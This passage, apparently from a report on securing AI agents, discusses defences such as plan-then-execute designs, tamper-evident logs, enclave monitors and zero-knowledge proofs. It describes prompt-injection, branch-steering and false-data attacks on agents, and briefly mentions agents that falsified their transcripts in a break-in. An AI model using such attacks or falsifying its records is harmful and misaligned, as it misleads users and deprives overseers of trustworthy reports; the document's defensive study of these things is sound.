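A more fundamental defence is to settle the agent's plan before it reads material that an attacker could have written. Researchers call this plan-then-execute. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines it with a strict separation between control (which steps the agent takes) and data (the values it uses in them). Following the account by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the Lisbon booking would work like this:

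1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program to search two websites, find the nearest suitable hotel, book it and email the employee.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs a price or a distance, a second model reads the listing and returns the value. This model can't change the program.
4. The software labels each value with its source and the people allowed to receive it. Before a booking or an email, it checks these labels against the company's rules.

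If a listing includes an instruction to send the employee's passport to the hotel, the agent won't send it, because the program contains no such step. Even a hotel owner who had read the whole program in advance couldn't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this guarantee to groups of agents that assign work to one another.

The design can't handle every task. If an employee asks the agent to "do whatever Alice's email says", the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. The agent may also become less capable on tasks the design can handle. Foerster and colleagues' version for agents that operate a computer through its screen retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

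A fixed plan also needs branches for different situations, and an attacker can try to influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement that looked like one got the agent to click through to another site.

An attacker doesn't need a published plan for that trick, because almost every web-browsing plan deals with cookie notices. Attackers can often guess more of the plan, since a website supports a limited number of tasks and planning models tend to write similar programs. Steering an agent is harder when the attacker needs several false readings that fit a specific plan, such as one for transferring funds. Publishing the plan would probably help attackers most in those cases.

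*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested Foerster and colleagues' fixed-plan design against 74 attacks, and 65 succeeded. Against an ordinary agent without a fixed plan, 67 succeeded. The tested design left out CaMeL's checks on data, so the result shows how little a fixed plan alone protects against this kind of attack.

Their own system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. It stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 ordinary runs. The attackers knew how COBRA worked but couldn't read the plan for the task, so this result doesn't prove that the plan would be safe to publish. The limits also have to be right. In a separate check of 30 cases, COBRA's planning model wrote one set that was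 too strict and one that was too loose.

### False data inside an approved step

The hotel owner may be able to exploit the agent's plan without adding a step or making the agent take a different branch. If the published plan is to book the nearest hotel rated above 8, the owner can claim that the hotel is 200 metres from the venue when it is two kilometres away. The agent then books the wrong hotel while following its plan exactly.

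*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of attack in 90 simulated cases with five models. In one case, a buyer was due a refund of $899.99 according to the platform's order record, but submitted evidence claiming $1,074.99. The attackers knew how the environment worked and what sort of decision their text might influence, but not the user's exact request.

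| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent, which checks actions against a policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL, with rules about trusted data | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Policies and fixed plans stopped few attacks because a refund was an approved action and only the amount was wrong. In a closer look at two of the models, they blocked at most 9.7% of the altered actions. The filter was good at removing text that gave the agent a new objective, and only 2.4% of those attacks succeeded. False statements about current facts looked more like ordinary data, and 12.1% of those attacks succeeded.

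With CaMeL, the agent seldom finished its tasks, which probably explains some of the low attack rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that requires each important value to come from a source with the authority to set it. The travel agent would take the distance from a map service and ignore the hotel's claim. The company could publish that rule safely as long as the hotel's owner couldn't alter the map. But for some facts, such as whether a room is quiet, the hotel may be the only source, and the agent would need independent evidence to catch a lie.

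### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Hofer and colleagues apply this principle to agents by assuming an attacker knows the prompts, the tools and how the agent calls them. Zingrillo and colleagues assume the attacker knows the design but not the plan for a particular task.

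The principle covers the company's rules and permissions: where the agent may book, which source is authoritative for each fact, who may receive an employee's details and which payments need approval. If knowing a rule lets an attacker get around it, the company should fix the rule. Keeping it secret would offer little protection, since an attacker might work it out by watching the agent.

The principle doesn't require the company to publish when a particular action will happen or what it will target. Permission checks can't stop a front-runner from using those details, because doing so breaks none of the agent's rules. The principle also doesn't require the company to publish its price ceiling in a negotiation, which a counterparty could likewise exploit without breaking those rules. The company can announce that its software enforces a spending cap without revealing the figure.

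Like a cipher's key, these details are specific to one use, and the company can change them. But they make poor keys, because a good key is random and a payment every Friday is easy to guess. The company should keep them private to protect its prices, but should never rely on their secrecy to stop an unauthorised payment.

### A test the company can run

The company can measure how much its plan helps an injector by comparing attacks on a copy of the agent when attackers can see the plan and when they can't. The attackers should have the same goals and resources in both cases. They must be free to write different text in each case, because the same text would work equally well whether or not its author had seen the plan.

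1. Set up the agent with fake money, accounts and websites. Choose a few hundred ordinary tasks, and pair each with a harmful result that the system's records can confirm.
2. Give one automated attacker the agent's rules and tools. Give an identical attacker the same information plus the plan, and start it afresh so that it can't reuse what the first one learned.
3. Let both choose where to plant their text. Allow them the same number of attempts and the same view of the agent's responses.
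4. Record whether the agent read the text and, separately, whether it caused the harmful result.
5. Repeat the test with the defences switched off, and then with only one part of the plan disclosed, such as the sources or the reasons.

Each attack should run several times because agents don't always respond in the same way. But repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence, so the precision depends mostly on the number of different tasks. Suppose the attackers succeed on 8 of 400 tasks (2%) with the plan hidden and 20 of 400 (5%) with it disclosed. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With only 100 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points, and the company couldn't tell whether disclosure mattered.

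If disclosure mainly raises the share of attacks that reach the agent, the company can withhold the names of its sources and publish the rest of the plan. If disclosure makes the agent more likely to act on the attacks it reads, the task or the reasons given in the plan are probably helping the attacker disguise them. A permission check that works only while the plan is hidden fails Kerckhoffs's test, and the company needs to fix it before publishing anything.

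The company can then estimate the cost of the difference. If it expects 20 serious attempts a month and a successful one costs $5,000, a rise of 3 percentage points in the success rate costs 20 × 0.03 × $5,000, or $3,000 a month. It should add this to any losses to front-runners and dealers from the same disclosure.

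## Acting so that an ally can read the plan and an opponent cannot

The company can publish its agent's rules, but it has to hide the timing and target of each trade from front-runners while letting the compliance officer follow what the agent is doing. It could send the officer a private message about each trade. Alternatively, the agent could choose actions that reveal its goal to the officer and very little to anyone else, much as a footballer's feint can fool a defender but not a teammate who has seen it before.

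Planning researchers have worked out when an agent can act so that an ally can read its plan and an opponent cannot. An ally is an observer the agent wants to inform, such as an overseer, and an opponent is an adversary who is watching.

### Two observers with different sensors

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B. Neither the ally nor the opponent knows which two the truck will deliver, so both start with six possible pairs. The ally has a database of barcodes that shows which factory each package came from, but the opponent cannot tell the packages apart.

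The ally has four possible pairs to consider if the truck takes one package from each factory, but knows which pair it is if the truck takes both from factory A. The opponent has six possible pairs to consider in both cases.

In the general problem, both observers know the agent's possible goals and how its actions work, but not which goal it has. Each observer has a sensor that turns the agent's actions into observations, and several actions may produce the same observation. After each observation, the observer discards the possibilities that no longer fit.

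Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, had already defined two kinds of plan for a single observer. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the true goal and leaves the observer with at least k possible goals. It is *j-legible* if it achieves the true goal and leaves at most j. The 2019 paper looks for one plan that is k-ambiguous to the opponent and j-legible to the ally. With n possible goals at the start, it scores a plan by

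goal difference = (goals left to the opponent − goals left to the ally) / (n − 1)

The truck scores 0.4 if it visits both factories and 1, the maximum, if it visits only factory A.

### Three goals and two purchases

Suppose the company's agent is about to buy two lots of tokens. It may need two lots of token B for one supplier (BB), one lot each of B and C for two suppliers (BC), or two lots of C (CC). Its true goal is BB.

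The agent can buy either token from a dealer, or buy B on a public exchange. The dealer sends the officer a confirmation that names the token. A rival trader can see that the agent has bought something from the dealer, but not what. Everyone can see a purchase on the exchange. If the agent buys both lots from the dealer, the observers' remaining goals are:

| Step | Officer sees | Officer's remaining goals | Trader sees | Trader's remaining goals |
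|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | BB, BC, CC | Nothing | BB, BC, CC |
| Agent buys B from the dealer | B from the dealer | BB, BC | A dealer purchase | BB, BC, CC |
| Agent buys B from the dealer | B from the dealer | BB | A dealer purchase | BB, BC, CC |

This plan is 3-ambiguous to the trader and 1-legible to the officer, so its goal difference is 1. If the agent made its first purchase on the exchange, the trader could rule out CC immediately. If it made both purchases there, the trader would learn the goal as soon as the officer did.

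The officer is certain of the goal only after the second purchase, which is too late to stop it. Both papers count the goals still possible at the end of the plan, so a good score doesn't mean that an overseer could have intervened. An agent can sometimes reveal its goal earlier by changing the order of its actions. In the 2018 paper's example, a robot that might be building a chair or a table can show that it's building a chair by starting with the seat, since both have legs. The trading agent can't do this, because BB and BC can both begin with a purchase of B.

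Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if all the goals are equally likely, a k-ambiguous plan gives the opponent at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true one, and a j-legible plan gives the ally at least a 1/j chance. The trader's chance here is one in three. But if the company needs two lots of B on nine Fridays out of ten, the trader is right 90% of the time by guessing BB, even though three goals are still possible.

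The agent's habits can also reveal its goal. If it uses the dealer only when its goal is BB, a trader who learns this will know the goal from the first purchase. The agent should use the dealer for all three goals, so that knowing how it plans doesn't help the trader.

### Why the ally needs an advantage

No plan can separate the two observers if the opponent starts with the same information as the ally and sees at least as much. Seeing at least as much means that anyone who had the opponent's observations could work out the ally's. The proof is short:

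1. Take any goal that the opponent cannot rule out. Some plan would achieve that goal and look to the opponent exactly like what the agent did.
2. The ally's observations follow from the opponent's, so that plan would also look the same to the ally.
3. The ally therefore cannot rule out the goal either.

The opponent's remaining goals are thus a subset of the ally's, and the goal difference can never be above zero.

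The agent cannot arrange its public trades to inform an officer who watches the blockchain without also informing a trader who watches the same blockchain and knows as much about the company. To learn more than the trader, the officer needs a better sensor (such as the dealer's confirmations), prior knowledge (such as an agreed code) or a key that decrypts what others cannot read. The proof assumes that both observers draw every conclusion they can, so a careless trader might still miss something, but the company shouldn't count on that.

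### Prior knowledge wears out

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game to study what happens when prior knowledge is the ally's only advantage. Two teammates share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, one teammate draws a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for the keyword at each of those positions. For 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other teammate and an interceptor then try to guess the code.

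On the first turn, the interceptor has a one in 24 chance of guessing the code. But the players reveal the code after every turn, so the interceptor learns which hints go with which digit. An interceptor who has seen "lightning" and "Zeus" used for the third keyword will guess that "storm" refers to it too. An agent that signals to its overseer with an agreed code has the same problem if outsiders can later see what each signal meant.

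Obscure hints take opponents longer to work out, but they help only if both teammates make the same associations. Lupu and colleagues wrote simple programs that chose and decoded hints using a table of word similarities. Two programs with the same table did well even with obscure hints. When the tables differed, most games ended in miscommunication once the program giving hints could choose from more than 128 per keyword. "Oil" was the 50th closest word to "fire" in one table but outside the top 1,000 in the other.

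Language models from early 2025 played badly. Most of them predicted that the interceptor would guess correctly on nearly every turn, but it did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted a correct guess even on the first turn, when the interceptor could only guess at random. They seem to have acted as if the interceptor knew their secret. Newer models may be much better at this, but a company should check before it lets an agent invent its own signals.

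### Finding a plan that separates them

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two methods for finding such plans. One, integer programming, uses yes-or-no variables to represent the agent's action at each step, the situations each observer still considers possible and the goals that remain. A solver then finds the plan with the largest goal difference for a fixed number of steps. The agent can also require that at least k goals remain possible for the opponent and at most j for the ally.

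The other method, heuristic search, builds a plan one action at a time, always extending the most promising candidate. It stops at the first plan that achieves the true goal within both limits. At first it tracks only one possible situation for each observer, then more if it can't find a plan. If a suitable plan exists, the search will eventually find one, though not necessarily the best.

The researchers tested the methods on six kinds of planning puzzle, with 30 problems of each kind. On the three simpler kinds, integer programming produced larger goal differences, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. Only the search could run on the three harder kinds, where its average goal differences were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.36. With five possible goals, the opponent therefore had only about one more goal left to consider than the ally did. The limits required only that the opponent have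 at least as many goals left as the ally, so stricter ones might have produced better plans or none at all. Even with these loose limits, seven of the 90 harder problems ran past 20 minutes.

Even with one observer, deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, as proved in the 2018 paper. The memory required can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Both methods also depend on the agent knowing what each observer can see and already knows. If a clerk at the dealer forwards the officer's confirmations to the trader, the trader learns the goal when the officer does, but the agent's calculations still give the plan a perfect score. It would be safer to plan for the best sensor the trader could plausibly have and the worst the officer might have.

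*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, warns that an agent may have to be harder for its friends to read in order to hide from its adversaries. For example, if the dealer's confirmations took a day to arrive, buying from the dealer would still hide the goal from the trader, but the officer would have to wait a day to learn it.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

An agent can also make its decisions partly at random, publish the odds, and tell only its overseer the result of each draw. The noise that helps hide a negotiator's limit works similarly.

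Suppose the company has one night guard and two rooms. One room contains servers worth $9,000 and the other contains parts worth $3,000. A thief can enter one room, and takes everything in it unless the guard is there. If the guard watches the servers with probability p, the thief expects to take

- 9,000 × (1 − p) from the server room
- 3,000 × p from the parts room

The company does best when these are equal, at p = 75%.

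| Guard's policy | What the thief knows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch the servers | The policy | $3,000 |
| Watch the servers on 75% of nights | The odds | $2,250 |
| Watch the servers on 75% of nights | The odds and tonight's draw | $4,500 |

The company can publish the 75% chance that the guard watches the servers and still do better than with any fixed schedule, but its loss doubles if the nightly draw leaks. A supervisor who has the draw can check whether the guard is in the right room tonight. An auditor who sees only past records can check whether the guard watched the servers on roughly 66 to 84 of the last 100 nights.

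Publishing the odds can be better than keeping them secret. Suppose the thief would lose $6,000 if caught, and the guard watches the servers on five nights out of eight. The thief can then expect to lose $375 in either room, so a thief who knows the odds stays at home, while one who doesn't might attempt the theft. But a thief who knew which room the guard would watch that night would take $5,250 on average.

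This is a simple *security game*, in which a defender spreads limited resources across several targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain that a defender who publishes the best odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose without seeing the other's strategy. This assumes that an attacker with two equally good options picks the one that suits the defender, which the defender can generally ensure by changing the odds slightly. They also prove that in a large class of these games, the best odds to publish are an equilibrium strategy even if the attacker can't see them, so the defender doesn't need to know how closely the attacker is watching. This second result may not hold if the attacker can hit several targets at once.

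The company's agent could announce that it will make its swap at a random minute within a four-hour window, and tell only the officer which minute. A trader who tried to buy just beforehand would have a one in 240 chance of picking the right minute. But a trader who knew the direction of the swap could buy before the window opened and wait, though the price might fall in the meantime. Randomising the time therefore makes front-running riskier but doesn't prevent it, so the agent still needs a private way to submit the trade.

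### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on a security game in 2007. They didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could have learned a fixed schedule by watching. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software, ARMOR, which the researchers built and which randomised road checkpoints from August 2007 and dog patrols from that November. ARMOR gave more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, and its designers assumed that attackers might know how likely each place was to be guarded. Officers could override the schedule, but the software warned them if their changes undermined the randomisation too much.

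*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years and that seizures of guns and drugs increased significantly after it was introduced. This is weak evidence that ARMOR deterred attacks, which were too rare to measure, and seizures could have risen for other reasons. Perrault's team includes one of ARMOR's designers.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that researchers had truly evaluated only one of these early applications in the field, a system for the Los Angeles metro. In a 21-day trial in 2013, patrols planned with it caught significantly more fare evaders than ordinary patrols. The researchers had redesigned the system after late trains and medical emergencies kept pulling officers off their original schedules. An agent's random schedule would also need to allow for interruptions.

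### Whether attackers gain from knowing about a defence

Attacks on image classifiers offer a way to measure the value of hiding the draw. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a model mislabels it. An attacker without access to the target model can develop the changes on a substitute and hope they also fool the target. A "defended" model is one that has been trained to resist such changes.

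Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, work they presented at a conference in May 2026, examined whether attackers benefit from knowing that a model is defended. They tested nine attacks on 181 models. The attacks generally worked better when the substitute matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. For one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the target models' average error rates were:

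| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended substitute and causes errors 36.41% of the time. If the developer instead secretly uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can cause errors at most 36.07% of the time, whether the substitute is defended or undefended. The announcement raises the error rate the attacker can cause by 0.34 percentage points.

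Fenaux and colleagues made the same comparison for all nine attacks on two image collections. Disclosure left the developer worse off by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and no worse off in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the developer 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on the other collection.

They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but in their game a transparent developer has to commit to a single model. A developer could instead publish the 21.53% probability and hide which model is in use. Because the attacker's gain in this game is exactly the developer's loss, knowing the odds wouldn't let the attacker exceed 36.07%. The developer therefore loses the 0.34 points by revealing which model was drawn, not by publishing the odds.

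### Opponents that keep learning

An opponent may also work out an agent's policy by watching it. Shymanski and Sen (2026), in *SARL*, trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid while an opponent tried to predict their next move and block it. The reward for each attempt was

(1 − |λ|) × P + λ × (2A − 1)

where P is 1 if the agent reaches its goal and −1 if it doesn't, and A is the share of its moves that a simple model predicts correctly. A positive λ rewards the agent for being predictable, and a negative one rewards it for being unpredictable. After training, each agent faced an opponent that updated its model every ten attempts. Over the last 100 of 1,000 attempts, the averages were:

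| Training | λ | Agent reached its goal | Opponent's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deception | −1 | 12.6% | 77.0% |
| Mild deception | −0.5 | 27.8% | 70.3% |
| Neutral | 0 | 18.0% | 80.6% |
| Mild transparency | 0.5 | 24.2% | 72.7% |
| Full transparency | 1 | 0.8% | 83.9% |

Mild deception and mild transparency both appear to beat neutral training, but each had only five runs and the margins of error overlap. The mildly transparent agents were also harder to predict than the neutral ones, so the reward for transparency didn't have its intended effect. The result for full transparency is misleading too, because setting λ to 1 removes any reward for reaching the goal. Those agents had succeeded only 6.6% of the time by the end of training.

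The opponent's improvement is the more useful finding. By the end of training, the neutral agent reached its goal 98.8% of the time and the prediction model was right about 46% of the time. Some of the later rise in accuracy probably came from the agents no longer making random exploratory moves. Even so, a company that tests its agent once against a fixed observer could badly underestimate how much an observer can learn over time. This kind of training also changes how predictable an agent is to everyone, so it can't replace the ally's advantage in sensors, knowledge or keys.

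### Showing what the agent will not do

Some overseers won't believe an agent's statement of its goal, particularly if they distrust its developer. *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner fears that it will steal valuables. The robot could close the door to the room that contains them so that it can't get in, which the researchers call preemptive commitment. Or it could take a longer route that stays well away from the room, which they call legible avoidance.

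To plan a commitment, their software penalises the robot for every step it takes while it could still break the rule, so the robot gives up that ability as soon as it can. This requires an action the robot can't undo. To plan avoidance, the software favours the actions a thief would be least likely to take, as long as the robot still does its job well enough.

In one study, 30 people each watched simulated robots that an unknown person had deployed near a valuable item, and could stop any that seemed dangerous. Eight people stopped the robot that made a commitment, four stopped the robot that took the most efficient route, and two stopped the robot that kept its distance. Ratings of overall trust didn't differ significantly, though participants thought the robot that kept its distance was less likely to intend damage. The commitment may have backfired because making it required the robot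 to approach the valuable item. The study was small and the stakes were low, but it suggests that a commitment can alarm an observer who doesn't yet understand it.

These signals can work even when everyone sees the same thing, because they show what the agent will avoid without necessarily revealing its goal. Before trading, the company's agent could lock its wallet so that it can pay only approved suppliers, and the officer could verify the lock. A front-runner who sees the lock learns little if the suppliers take several different tokens, but if they all take B, it learns which token the agent is about to buy.

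## Choosing disclosures that only an overseer can read

An agent can inform the compliance officer without informing a front-runner only if the officer has something the front-runner lacks, such as a better sensor or a decryption key. A company can create that advantage in several ways, which differ in what the officer can verify, whether the officer can still stop the trade, and how much outsiders learn anyway.

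| Means | What the officer can verify | Can the officer stop the swap? | What outsiders still learn | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | What the agent did, if the log is accurate | Only by watching it live | Nothing, unless the log leaks | In use |
| Encryption to the officer | The whole plan | Yes, if the wallet needs the officer's signature | When messages go out, and their length | In use |
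| Commitment opened later | That nobody changed the plan afterwards | No | That a plan exists | In use on blockchains |
| Delayed publication | Whatever the company publishes | No | The same, later | In use in securities markets |
| Monitor in an enclave | That an agreed program checked the plan | Yes, automatically | The verdict, if anyone publishes it | Pilots on related tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the trade met one stated rule | Yes, if the wallet needs the proof | The rule, and that the trade met it | In use for simple rules about numbers; research for a large model's reasoning |
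| Redacted public version, full official one | The full document | Only if the full version arrives in time | Everything outside the gaps | In use, partly by law |

"In use" here means only that somebody runs a working version. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, applies a similar standard to 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while they run. Large providers already operate the underlying technology for 15 of them. But Ansari rates none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The pattern is still plausible, because whoever controls the machine has the most ways to deceive an inspector.

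### A log that the agent cannot rewrite

The firm that runs an agent can already see all of its inputs and outputs, so keeping a private log requires little new technology. Chan and colleagues propose such logs mainly for working out who was responsible after an incident. An officer who reads the log on Monday can find out why Friday's payment went to the wrong address, but it is too late to stop the payment.

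The officer can't trust the log if the agent can edit it, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified their transcripts. Separate software should therefore write the entries, and each entry should contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before. Changing an entry then changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the officer the latest fingerprint each evening, they can detect any change to the entries before it.

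This doesn't show that Tuesday's entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. To check that, the officer needs a second record from someone else. Exchanges and banks can log the requests that reach them, and if the exchange recorded 41 swaps while the company's log has 40, the officer can look for the missing one. Agents can also start other agents to do part of the work. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, there was no method for detecting this, so it would be sensible to log every use of the company's wallet or passwords, whichever agent is responsible.

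### Encrypting the plan to the officer

To give the officer a say before the trade, the company can encrypt the plan with the officer's public key, so that only the officer's private key can open it. The agent's software also signs the message, so the officer can tell where it came from.

The officer can't stop a plan just by reading it, so the company also needs a wallet that requires signatures from both the agent and the officer. Such wallets have been common on blockchains for years. The officer's signature has to cover the exact tokens, maximum amount, recipient and deadline. If it covers only "Friday's supplier payment", an attacker who hijacks the agent can get approval for one swap and carry out another.

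Outsiders can't read the message, but some may see that the agent sent one. If the agent writes to the officer only when it is about to trade, those outsiders can tell that a trade is coming. The agent can remove this clue by sending messages of a fixed length at fixed times, many of them empty, which takes almost no extra resources.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide amounts and recipients, already has a version of this channel. The owner of a hidden account can give an auditor a "viewing key", which lets the auditor see the account's transactions but not spend from it. The key suits investigation better than approval, because it shows transactions that the owner has already sent. It also reveals much more than one payment, so the company would want a separate account for each auditor's area of responsibility.

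### Committing to a plan and opening it later

A commitment publicly fixes a plan without revealing it. The company publishes a hash of the plan before the trade and the plan itself afterwards. Anyone can then hash the published plan and check that the result matches the earlier hash.

A hash is practically impossible to run backwards, but that doesn't protect a secret with few possible values. Suppose the company publishes a hash of the trade size alone, and the size is a whole number from 1 to 10,000. An observer can hash all 10,000 numbers and find the match in well under a second on a laptop. Including the token and the minute of the trade in the hash adds little protection. With 20 possible tokens and 240 possible minutes, there are 48 million combinations, and a graphics card can try them all in under a second.

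The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value that the company keeps secret until it opens the commitment:

commitment = H(plan, salt)

With a salt of 256 random bits, an observer who guesses the right plan still can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Each commitment needs a new salt. If the company used the same salt for every Friday's trade, opening last week's commitment would reveal it, and anyone could then test 10,000 sizes against this week's commitment. Each part of the plan should also have its own commitment and salt, so that the company can open the size to an auditor and leave the goal sealed.

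A company can cheat without breaking the hash. It could publish separate commitments to a purchase and a sale, then open whichever looks better afterwards, or it could refuse to open a plan that went badly. The officer should expect exactly one commitment for each period and treat an unopened one as a violation. If the company publishes a commitment every hour, even when the plan is "no trade", observers also can't infer from a commitment that a trade is coming.

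A commitment can later prove what the agent had planned, but on its own it doesn't let an overseer read the plan in time to veto it. It works better alongside encryption. The agent encrypts the plan and the salt and sends them to the officer, who decrypts them and checks that they produce the published hash before signing the hash. If there is a dispute in March, an auditor can establish that the officer approved this plan in January, not one written afterwards.

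### Publishing after a delay

Securities regulators have long relied on delayed publication. EU investment firms have to report the full details of their trades to a regulator by the end of the next working day. The public usually learns the price and size much sooner, but for the largest bond trades, publication can wait for up to four weeks. A dealer who has just bought a large block of bonds can use that time to sell them before rivals learn how many it holds and trade against it, as the large traders do in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

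US rules instead hide part of the size. The public feed for investment-grade corporate bonds shows any trade above $5 million as "5MM+". Revealing that minimum after the trade does less harm than revealing it beforehand would, but rivals still learn that somebody may have a large position to unwind.

In both systems the regulator reads about a trade that has already happened, so it can punish misconduct but not prevent it.

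A company that delays publishing an agent's plan should count the delay from the end of the last connected action. If the agent splits the 200-unit swap into four swaps of 50, publishing the plan after the first swap exposes the other three. A delay doesn't protect a plan that repeats every Friday, so for regular payments the company could publish only totals.

### A monitor inside an enclave

Software in a hardware enclave can check a plan without any person seeing it. The closest working example checks a model instead of a plan. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test in which outside evaluators questioned a Google model. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

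Evaluators had wanted this for some time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that the usual forms of access did too little to protect privacy, particularly the evaluator's. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the new arrangement works:

1. Google prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
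2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software inside and compares it with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to.
4. Each side uploads its material, and each reviews the other's code, in which the owner may have blacked out secret passages.
5. The test runs once both have approved, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on.

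The evaluator needs some assurance that blacked-out code won't copy the questions and send them to Google. In the full design, software confirms that the hidden passages call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The pilot lacked this check because the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, depended on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI, the institute that ran one set of questions, knew this and went ahead with code that it couldn't fully inspect.

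AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. Google's services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm that it was the version they had approved. *Double Blind Evals* was written mostly by employees of Google and of OpenMined, whose software ran the test, but it reports these gaps plainly. The arrangement was still safer for AVERI than typing its questions into Google's ordinary interface, where Google would have received them as plain text.

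Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 post by Nvidia, the chip's maker, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The legal agreements and code reviews took more effort.

A trading company could use the same arrangement with different secrets. The auditor would supply confidential rules for spotting suspicious plans, and the company would supply the plans. Keeping the rules from the agent's developers would stop them from tuning it to evade those rules, and the auditor's staff couldn't trade on plans they never read. If a plan passed, the enclave would sign it, and the wallet would pay only with that signature. Anthropic has raised a similar idea as a possible future safeguard for its own servers, where a model would run only with a signature from a safety classifier.

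The gain comes from having people read fewer plans. In the invented monitoring test, the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 honest swaps a month. A corrupt officer who read only the flagged plans could help someone sandwich 100 honest swaps a month instead of 10,000. At $50 a sandwich, the largest possible loss would fall from $500,000 a month to $5,000.

The auditor should still limit how many verdicts it gives, because someone who could submit invented plans and see which ones passed would gradually learn the auditor's rules. A seller can find a buyer's maximum price in the same way, by repeatedly submitting new costs to a verifier.

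### Proving that a trade kept a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. If the company's rule is that no swap may exceed 300 units, the company can prove that this week's swap complies without revealing its size.

Such a proof can start from a commitment with some arithmetic built in. The company publishes

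C = g^q × h^r

where q is the trade size, r is a random salt, and g and h are public values in a mathematical system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from C to q and r. Anyone can now calculate g^300 / C, which is a commitment to 300 − q. The proof then has three parts:

1. The company writes 300 − q in binary. If q is 200, the difference is 100, or 001100100 in nine digits.
2. It publishes a commitment to each digit and proves that each one is either 0 or 1, without showing which.
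3. Anyone can check that the nine commitments combine to give the commitment to 300 − q.

Nine binary digits can't represent a negative number, so q can't be more than 300. A similar proof for q itself rules out a negative trade size.

The same arithmetic lets an auditor confirm how much the company traded in a month without learning the size of any one swap. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two sizes. At the end of the month, the auditor can multiply all the commitments together, and the company can open the product by revealing the total size and the total of the salts.

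Proofs about simple numbers take little computation and are in daily use. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) fits a proof about a 64-digit binary number into under 700 bytes. Monero, another cryptocurrency that hides amounts, adopted the method that year to show that nobody is creating money. Proofs about an AI model's output are far harder because they have to cover billions of calculations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is of little use to an agent that trades every few minutes, though later methods are probably faster.

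A proof also shows only that the trade met the stated rule. An agent can satisfy a 300-unit cap on each swap and still move 400 units by making two swaps of 200, so the cap should apply to the day's total. If a thief has added an address to the list of approved suppliers, a proof that this address is on the list will still be valid. The proof concerns the number inside the commitment, so the wallet has to check that the trade it sends uses that number.

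The rule should also set only an upper limit, because proving that the trade is "between 150 and 300" units would reveal its minimum size to a sandwich attacker.

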